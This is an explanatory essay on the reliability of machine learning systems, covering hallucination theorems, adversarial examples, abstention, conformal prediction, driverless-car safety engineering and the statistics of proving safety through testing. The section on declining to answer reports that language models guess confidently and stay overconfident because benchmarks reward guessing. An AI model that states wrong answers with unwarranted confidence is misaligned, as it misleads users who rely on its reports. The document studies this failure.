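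The proof is a version of the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We number the models in a list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. If we instead make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

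The proof is valid. It shows that for any model, a set of correct answers can be constructed so that the model doesn't match it, but it doesn't show that arithmetic, medicine or traffic is such a set. A short program can add whole numbers without error, for example. Xu and colleagues conclude that models must hallucinate when people use them as general problem solvers, but that conclusion applies to a machine that would have to be right about everything.

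Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but show that it implies little about how often a model makes errors. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, because those questions may almost never be asked. For comparison, suppose that someone picks a positive whole number, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of picking one is about one in a million.

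They then prove that, given enough correct examples, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. Their method simply memorises every question and answer in the training data. This works because long questions are rare, and with enough data the model will have seen nearly all the short ones that people ask. But it would take an absurd amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and because the proof assumes nothing about language, none of them can be ruled out. Suzuki and colleagues use a no-free-lunch argument to show that no method can avoid needing such quantities without further assumptions. They offer the first result as a reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable, and it gives no practical route to a reliable model.

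An error rate can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. A rate that starts at 1% and halves every year is below one in a hundred million after 20 years, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues holds throughout.

Kalai and colleagues come closer to predicting an actual rate. Their theorem concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to make them helpful or truthful. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. A base model gives every statement a probability, so an engineer can turn it into a classifier that accepts statements above a certain probability as valid and rejects the rest. If that classifier often mistakes false statements for true ones, the model will also generate false statements:

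error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The ratio is small for a question like a person's birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is usually small for a base model, because training it to predict text rewards accurate probabilities.

The bound becomes simple for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at them. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text.

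In this decomposition, these wrong birthdays are mostly estimation error. The name in the question determines the date, but the training text doesn't include the date. Adding the missing facts or giving the model a database to search would help. Kalai and colleagues also point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a list of questions and answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, that reply would count as a hallucination whenever the question has another answer.

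### Errors that someone goes looking for

A very low probability of error is reassuring only when nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that a person has altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a bus can make a classifier label it an ostrich, though people see no difference. Researchers have also fooled classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs.

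Ordinary training lowers the average error over the inputs that occur naturally. An attacker cares about the worst error within reach of each input:

average error = E[error(x)]

worst-case error = E[max over small changes c of error(x + c)]

Deliberate and random changes of the same size can have very different effects. A very simple classifier might take a million brightness values, multiply each by +1 or −1, and decide by whether the total is positive. An attacker who knows these weights can raise the total by a million by brightening every pixel with a +1 by one level and darkening every pixel with a −1 by one level. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about a thousand. An engineer who tested the classifier with random noise would probably conclude that it was robust.

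Neural networks are more complicated but respond to tiny changes in a similar way. Attackers can find the harmful pattern with the same calculation that developers use in training, applied to the pixels instead of the parameters.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers produce such examples during training and teach the network the right answers. It helps, but it takes more computation, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and protects mainly against the kinds of change the developers included. In 2025 the strongest classifiers on a standard test of very small photographs labelled more than 90% correctly, but only about three-quarters when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. Language models are similarly vulnerable to carefully worded prompts, and many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

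### Declining to answer

A system that is allowed to decline questions can also avoid mistakes by not answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarises work by Kalai and colleagues, states that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It also states that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970, and engineers call the resulting policy Chow's rule: answer only if the probability of being right is above a threshold set by the costs. Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is better than refusing when

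p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 90% with a penalty of 9 and to 99% with a penalty of 99.

In the foggy frames the best answer, "bag", is right 90% of the time. A classifier with a 99% confidence threshold therefore declines all 2,000 of them, and its errors fall from 200 to zero. But it also declines 1,800 frames that it would have got right, or nine for every error avoided. A chatbot that declines to answer can leave its user no worse off than before, but a moving car still has to respond to the object ahead when its classifier declines to identify it.

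Engineers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the fog example, the risk is 0.2% at full coverage and zero at 98%. On real tasks, risk usually falls more gradually as coverage drops, because systems are sometimes confident but wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple form of abstention on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The published scores imply roughly the following results:

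| Model | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Right, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 37% → 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Many errors remained in all four models.

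All four also lost accuracy, the figure used in most public rankings. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. A model that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance on such a test, so developers who select models by these scores encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, and checking for agreement improved every model's score.

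But Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, and the models were still badly overconfident. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

The wording of an answer is a poor guide to those probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of language models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, someone judging only by how doubtful they sounded would tell which was which 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models expressed these doubts without being asked. Asking a model directly for its confidence, or examining its internal activity, can reveal more.

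Conformal prediction gives engineers a guarantee without requiring them to trust the model's confidence. They set aside, say, 999 labelled images that the network has not trained on. They give each image a score, which is high if the network assigned a low probability to the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as a cut-off. For a new image, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The output may be "child", or "child or bag" if the network can't distinguish them, in which case the system can decline to choose.

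If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 99%. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, although a bad one will produce large, unhelpful sets. The guarantee requires the old and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. An attacker who alters the new image breaks this assumption, as does a change in the conditions of use.

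The guarantee is also an average over all images. Children in fog make up only 0.2% of the frames in the example, so a system could leave "child" out of the set for all of them and still meet a 99% target. Similarly, the 99% need not hold for the images that receive a single label. If half of the images receive one, up to 2% of those labels could be wrong.

Lower target error rates require more labelled data. With fewer than 1/α − 1 labelled examples, the method can guarantee an error rate of at most α only by including every possible label, which amounts to always refusing to answer. For an error rate of one in a billion, engineers would need 999,999,999 labelled images before the system could rule out any label.

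## Can the open world be split into parts that are each made safe?

A guarantee that holds on average can fail completely for a small group, such as the children in fog. Safety engineers avoid this by dividing a system's world into situations and making the system safe in each one. For a driverless car, they would have to list what can happen on a road.

### The classical procedure

Engineers first set the boundaries of the operational design domain and divide it into scenarios. For each scenario, they list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and choose safeguards. They turn the safeguards into testable requirements, build the system, test it against those requirements and monitor it in use.

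In the lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich illustrates this with a lorry on a motorway. In one scenario, a car cuts in front of the lorry from the left. The lorry could hit the car, swerve into another vehicle, leave the road or be hit from behind. To prevent these accidents, the lorry should keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead and slow down when another vehicle overtakes. These rules lead to requirements for its cameras, brakes, steering and brake lights, and for its controller's response time.

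Engineers can look for hazards by working forwards from the failure of each part, as in failure mode and effects analysis, or backwards from a harm to its causes, as in a fault tree. A fatal collision in this scenario requires a close cut-in, a failure to slow down and an impact hard enough to kill. The vehicle will fail to slow down if its cameras miss the car cutting in, its controller reacts late or its brakes fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent events that must all occur, and add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them is enough.

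Suppose that a close cut-in happens once in ten hours and that one such collision in 100 kills someone. Dietterich's example allows one death per 100 million hours. If p is the probability that the lorry fails to slow down,

0.1 × p × 0.01 ≤ 1/100,000,000, or p ≤ 1/100,000

If the designers divide this equally among the cameras, the controller and the brakes, the cameras can miss at most one cut-in in 300,000. Cut-ins alone would then use up the whole allowance, so the real limit has to be stricter.

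### Adapting the procedure to learned components

A learned component's only specification is its training data, so the National Academies committee suggests writing requirements for that data. For each scenario, engineers decide how many examples the component needs and how they must vary, for instance in weather, lighting or the height of other vehicles. They train the component on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy and use the curve to estimate how many examples it needs to reach the target accuracy. A separate team collects the test data, so that one team's mistake is less likely to affect both the training and test data.

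Each scenario also has its own accuracy target. Suppose that 10,000 of a million test images show cyclists at night. A network that misses 20% of those cyclists and gets 0.1% of the other images wrong makes 2,990 errors, or about 0.3%. The overall error rate is low, but the network is dangerous to cyclists at night. With a separate target for cyclists at night, engineers would reject the network and collect more images of that kind.

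Engineers can also search for dangerous cases instead of waiting for them. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that takes recorded traffic, alters the movements of other vehicles and keeps the changes that give the worst results. These changes increased a driving system's collisions by 376%. After retraining on these cases, the system still crashed in 17.7% of the simulations.

Such figures exaggerate the danger of ordinary driving, because the program picks difficult cases on purpose. To correct for this, engineers give each case a weight:

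weight = (frequency in ordinary use) ÷ (frequency in the simulation)

Dietterich gives the example of a system that finds runways in images. It failed on 57.2% of the samples that a search program chose. After correcting for how often each case occurs in ordinary use, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, close to the 0.6% measured on randomly drawn samples. The correction works only if engineers know how often each case occurs.

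The tests also leave gaps between the cases. A car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30 metres should do so at 25 metres, but nothing in a neural network guarantees this. Dietterich proposes taking two similar training examples, x₁ and x₂, and finding where between them the network f departs furthest from a straight line:

largest gap = max over α from 0 to 1 of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

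Engineers can use a large gap to decide where to collect another example. To do this, they would have to blend descriptions of the scene, such as distances and speeds, because blending the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure. The available methods for finding the largest gap may be too slow for large networks.

### Ninety-five trillion combinations

The number of possible situations is the product of the number of values each factor can take, as Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, point out. If engineers describe a road by 20 factors, such as rain, light and traffic density, and give each factor five values, the number of combinations is

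5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

Testing one combination per second would take about three million years. Many are impossible, such as snow on a hot day, and many others make no difference to the car, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones matter.

Software testers often deal with this by covering every pair of values. Here there are 4,750 pairs, and each test includes 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. But some dangers arise only when more than two factors combine. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of heavy rain on a tight bend, at 100 km/h or more, when the third vehicle ahead brakes hard. Each of these conditions is ordinary, and a set of tests could cover every pair without including all four together.

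The meaning of a scene can also depend on how its parts are combined. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker who holds a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for the first and drive on when the way is clear, but for the second it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car trained on thousands of people, poles and stop signs may still confuse the two.

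Grouping situations into broader categories shortens the list but can make it useless. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that a catalogue with only two entries, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", covers everything. With narrower categories, engineers need more data to be confident that none is missing. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. To have a 95% chance of seeing a category that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, engineers need to record about 30,000 scenarios. They have to choose the figure of one in 10,000, since they can't measure the frequency of something they have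 never seen.

### Giving each situation a probability

Another approach is to sample the combinations instead of covering them, as an opinion poll samples voters. The sample must have the same mix as the real world. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. A test set that covers every pair of values also has the wrong mix, because it includes rare and common values about equally often.

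Wiesbrock proposes modelling the operational design domain as a probability distribution. Engineers list the things a vehicle can meet and their properties. They state how common each property is and how the properties depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm calculates how likely each combination is, and a program draws test cases in those proportions. Engineers should keep subdividing a category until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within it.

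This removes the need to visit all 95 trillion combinations. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve the ideal subdivision in practice, and demonstrates the method on railways, where a train's surroundings are easier to describe than a city street. The model also contains only what its makers thought to include. Even if they include a situation that occurs once in a million drives, 10,000 test drives have only a 1% chance of containing it. A sample that estimates everyday performance well can therefore miss most rare dangers, which engineers still need to search for.

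### When people react and the world changes

People react to what a car does, which makes it harder to judge whether the car handled a scenario safely. Suppose its designers require it to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. In an example from Dietterich, a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. To find such near misses, engineers have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not reacted.

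They also have to predict what people will do next. A program can learn to draw a region that will probably contain a pedestrian's path, and the car can stay out of that region. In *Limits of probabilistic safety guarantees when considering human uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue that current learning methods are poorly suited to drawing regions that contain the path with the very high probability that safety requires.

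Even a complete catalogue would go out of date, for example when new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. The National Academies committee describes several ways it can arise. The training data may omit part of the domain, such as stop signs in a snowstorm, or come from a simulation that differs from real roads. Cases that are rare in the training data can also be more common in use. Suppose a medical system errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. At the university hospital that supplied its training data, 2% of cases are rare, and its overall error rate is about 1.4%. At a rural hospital where they make up 30%, its error rate is 6.7%.

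### The long tail

The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Engineers can't list the kinds they have never seen, but they can estimate how often such kinds will turn up. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which is also behind the earlier result about birthdays. If a log contains n events, and f₁ of them belong to types that appear only once,

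P(the next event is of a new type) ≈ f₁ / n

If a company has logged 50,000 unusual events, and 2,000 of them are the only one of their type, then the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 4%. An event picked at random from the log has a 2,000 in 50,000 chance of being unlike all the others in type, and the next event is about as likely to be unlike everything already logged.

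The estimate assumes that the world stays the same, and it depends on how finely the company divides events into types. Many more types will appear only once if the company records the species, the time of day and the weather than if it treats "animal on the road" as one type. The estimate also doesn't show whether the new events will be dangerous.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows how much the tail can matter. Two hypothetical cars each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Over a billion miles of testing, each car meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers fix every kind they see.

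| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, if every fix works | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars had the same failure rate before the fixes, but a billion miles of testing hardly improved the second one. The Good–Turing formula would have distinguished them, because almost none of the first car's surprises would be of a type seen only once, compared with about 99% of the second car's. A company with a good log can therefore tell whether fixing known cases will help much.

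It is uncertain whether real roads are more like the first case or the second, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on one of the slides. Pal and colleagues looked for long tails in other fields. They counted a situation as poorly covered if it appeared fewer than five times in the data. By that standard, about 95% of the situations a fitness tracker would encounter were poorly covered, as were about 95% of cases in a set of hospital records. But the hospital data had only 275 admissions, divided by diagnosis, so few diagnoses could have appeared five times. Their results show how quickly a small dataset runs short of examples when it is divided into fine categories, but they are weak evidence about a fleet that drives millions of miles.

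### Why a learned system is hard to divide

Engineers would also like to divide the car itself and test its parts separately. In a typical design, a group of networks detects objects, a program combines the detections into a map, and a planner uses the map to choose a path. An early mistake can cause later ones. If a camera network misses a cyclist, the planner may choose a path through the cyclist even if the planner itself makes no error.

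Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call a mistake primary if it begins in a component and propagated if a faulty input triggers it. They model the error rate of a later component as

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors. Each error by an earlier component, at a time tⱼ, raises the later component's error rate. β sets how fast that increase fades, and α is the average number of further errors each earlier error causes. In one of their simulations, two earlier components each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, λ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.3. The later component's average rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. An engineer who tested it with perfect inputs would measure 0.5 and miss about a fifth of its errors.

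They also ran a simulated car with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They introduced detection errors at rates typical of snow, rain and fog, and tried to predict how often the car would then fail to locate objects. Their model did about as well as standard reliability models, which ignore propagation, when the weather stayed the same, and much better when bad weather came and went. The study covers only the step from detecting objects to locating them, so it doesn't show how often such errors lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

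Bad weather can also lead to common-cause failures, since it affects both sensors at once. In the simulated fog, each detector had a 60% chance of error.

Repairs are hard to confine to one part as well, since retraining can fix one error and introduce another. Koopman recalls an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not trained on rainy days or construction zones. Teaching it that yellow shapes can be people might lead it to mistake some yellow signs for people. Suppose a car has passed 10,000 scenario tests, and retraining creates an independent 1 in 10,000 chance that it will now fail each one. The chance that it fails at least one is about 63%, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after each repair. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for, and suspects that this is more common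 when one large network handles everything from camera to steering.

### The edge-case argument

In this debate, an edge case is a situation that a system's training data covers poorly or not at all. In August 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* that edge cases are endless and that nobody had built a driverless car that could deal with them. Marcus thinks learned systems rely too much on their data and too little on reasoning. A person who has never seen a parade can work out that it's best to stop and wait, but a car may not recognise the crowd as people.

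Koopman's work makes the argument stronger because it relies only on new combinations of ordinary things, and there are far too many of those to collect. If the tail is heavy, fixing each problem after it occurs barely changes the failure rate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown dangers may cost more than any company can afford. A learned system also tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so it may not detect that it needs help. On this view, a company could collect data for decades and still have a car that makes serious mistakes at a fairly steady rate.

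In one version of the argument, Koopman writes that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case. No evidence could then show that edge cases weren't the cause, so this version proves little. The definition also groups mistakes in common situations with mistakes in rare ones. Robotaxis have had trouble with school buses, for example, which Tech Brew (2026) describes as too common to count as edge cases.

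A better reply is that a car doesn't need separate training for each situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if the system has never encountered it. A car that avoids solid objects doesn't need to distinguish a sofa from a fridge. When a car can't identify an object, the National Academies committee recommends that it slow down, move closer for a better view and leave a wide margin if the object looks able to move.

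This changes the result of Koopman's calculation. If general caution is enough to handle 99% of the second car's 100,000 kinds of surprise, its unsafe surprises fall from one per million miles to one per 100 million, even though its engineers have never listed those kinds. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) itself concludes that cars will need to cope with situations nobody foresaw. People also meet situations they have never seen, and usually handle them.

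The dispute is then about how often a car copes with an unfamiliar situation or at least notices that it is unfamiliar. A network may learn only the features it needs to separate the classes in its training data. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network was trained on six classes of small photographs and then given pictures from four new classes. Many of the new pictures produced internal values much like those of a familiar class, so no detector that relied on those values could have identified them as new. Training on more varied data helps but can't guarantee that every new object will produce values unlike those of familiar classes. Caution can also be dangerous, since a car that slows sharply on a motorway may cause a collision.

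Driverless cars now operate on a large scale despite the edge cases. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 200 million driverless miles, and reports that the company thinks better AI alone isn't enough for safe operation. Companies also employ remote assistants whom a car can ask for help. Koopman considers them essential, but they make mistakes too. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus in January 2026 after consulting one.

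### Accidents without broken parts

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complex systems can't be made safe by attending carefully to each part. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, an indicator light made it look closed, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Each problem was small, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

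Perrow expected such accidents in systems that are both complex, so that their parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because the design makes them inevitable, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. On the aircraft carriers they studied, even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and crews trained constantly and reported their own mistakes. Karl Weick and colleagues later described the habits these high-reliability organisations share, such as treating every small anomaly as a sign that something may be wrong. Dietterich draws on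 their work to suggest that operators of AI systems count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone.

The two theories are hard to test against each other. A long period without accidents may be due to good management or to luck, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict how long such a period should last. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seems to favour the high-reliability school. But Sagan found so many close calls, some involving the safety systems themselves, that Perrow's view seemed the better fit.

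Nancy Leveson, whose gas tank example appeared earlier, thinks that both sides confuse reliability with safety. Her examples of accidents in which every part behaved as designed include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of its legs unfolding had probably produced a sensor signal that the software took for a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

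Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers ask which actions keep the system safe, and how each could go wrong even if nothing breaks. For the lorry, they would consider what happens if it doesn't brake, brakes when no car has cut in, brakes too late or releases the brakes too soon. They ask the same questions about the people and organisations around it, including managers and regulators. Budget cuts and staff reductions can gradually make a system more dangerous while every component still passes its tests.

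Fleets of driverless cars show why this wider view matters. Marcus describes ten cars that lost contact with their control centre in August 2023 and stopped in the middle of a busy street. Stopping may be sensible for one car, but ten stationary cars can block the road. Koopman warns that a power cut could lead many robotaxis to request remote help at once. Each request would be reasonable, but there might not be enough assistants to answer them all.

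## How much testing would it take to show that a system is safe?

A car's makers can't list every situation it may encounter, but they can drive it for a long time and count what goes wrong. A road test can expose dangers that nobody thought of, and engineers can run one without understanding how the car's networks work. But safe systems rarely fail, so even a long test may produce few failures to count, or none.

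### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−np) when p is small. After n clean trials, an engineer can reject any value of p that would have made such a run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest value that the engineer can't reject satisfies

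exp(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a system fails, on average, at most once in 100 trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same rule works for hours of operation. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies it to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Showing that a system meets the most lenient limit for level 1, one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 machines could complete in about four months. The most lenient limit for level 4 takes 300 million hours. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the test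 would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one machine. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would fail the test more than 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe. Good systems often fail the test too. A system that averages exactly one failure per billion hours has only a 5% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure, and one that is ten times more reliable has a 74% chance.

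Ladkin adds that the rule holds only under strict conditions. The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test, engineers must detect every failure, and the chance of failing must not depend on what the system did before. In one case, developers assured assessors that the software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the software soon stopped working properly. A record of failure-free use in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

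### Why finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 argue that it would take too long to test whether software meets the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If engineers tested one copy, they would wait over a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years for the first failure, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

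Engineers normally fix each bug as it appears, however, and a reliability growth model uses the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. In a curve fitted to these figures, the failure rate falls by about three quarters with each repair.

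The program in their example handles ten inputs per second, or 360,000 per mission, so it may fail on at most one input in about 360 trillion. If the curve continued to hold, engineers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs, and finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures generously assume that a pattern from the first six repairs continues until the failure rate is hundreds of billions of times lower.

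Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and engineers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

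A repair can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be. To be confident in the last repair, engineers have to run the program for a long time without failure, which brings them back to the original problem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what such a run is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure,

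P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

A company might point to its careful methods instead. If ten earlier products built the same way all met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it will miss its target, and the estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones.

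Testing the parts separately takes less time, but it doesn't show how often they fail together. The three channels in the earlier aviation example, which each fail once in 1,000 hours, need only about 3,000 hours each without a failure. The figure of one failure in a billion hours for all three assumes that they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so a program is more likely to fail where another has failed. Engineers can't measure a very low rate of joint failure without testing the combined system, which again takes billions of hours.

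In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail only once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B, designed two decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit to what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect. Other researchers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

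### 275 million miles

Cars have a much easier target than aircraft because human drivers crash fairly often. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a test without any deaths, the rule of three gives

n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

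A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete this test. A driverless car exactly as safe as a human driver would probably fail, since it would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and A the true improvement, so that A = 0.2 means 20% fewer deaths. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes

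n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × λ₀)

If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 11 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. The gap has to be that large because chance alone typically moves a count of 99 up or down by about ten. Five billion miles would be enough if the company accepted a 50% chance of missing the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise from 11 billion to 215 billion miles, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

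Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require fewer miles:

| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
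| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

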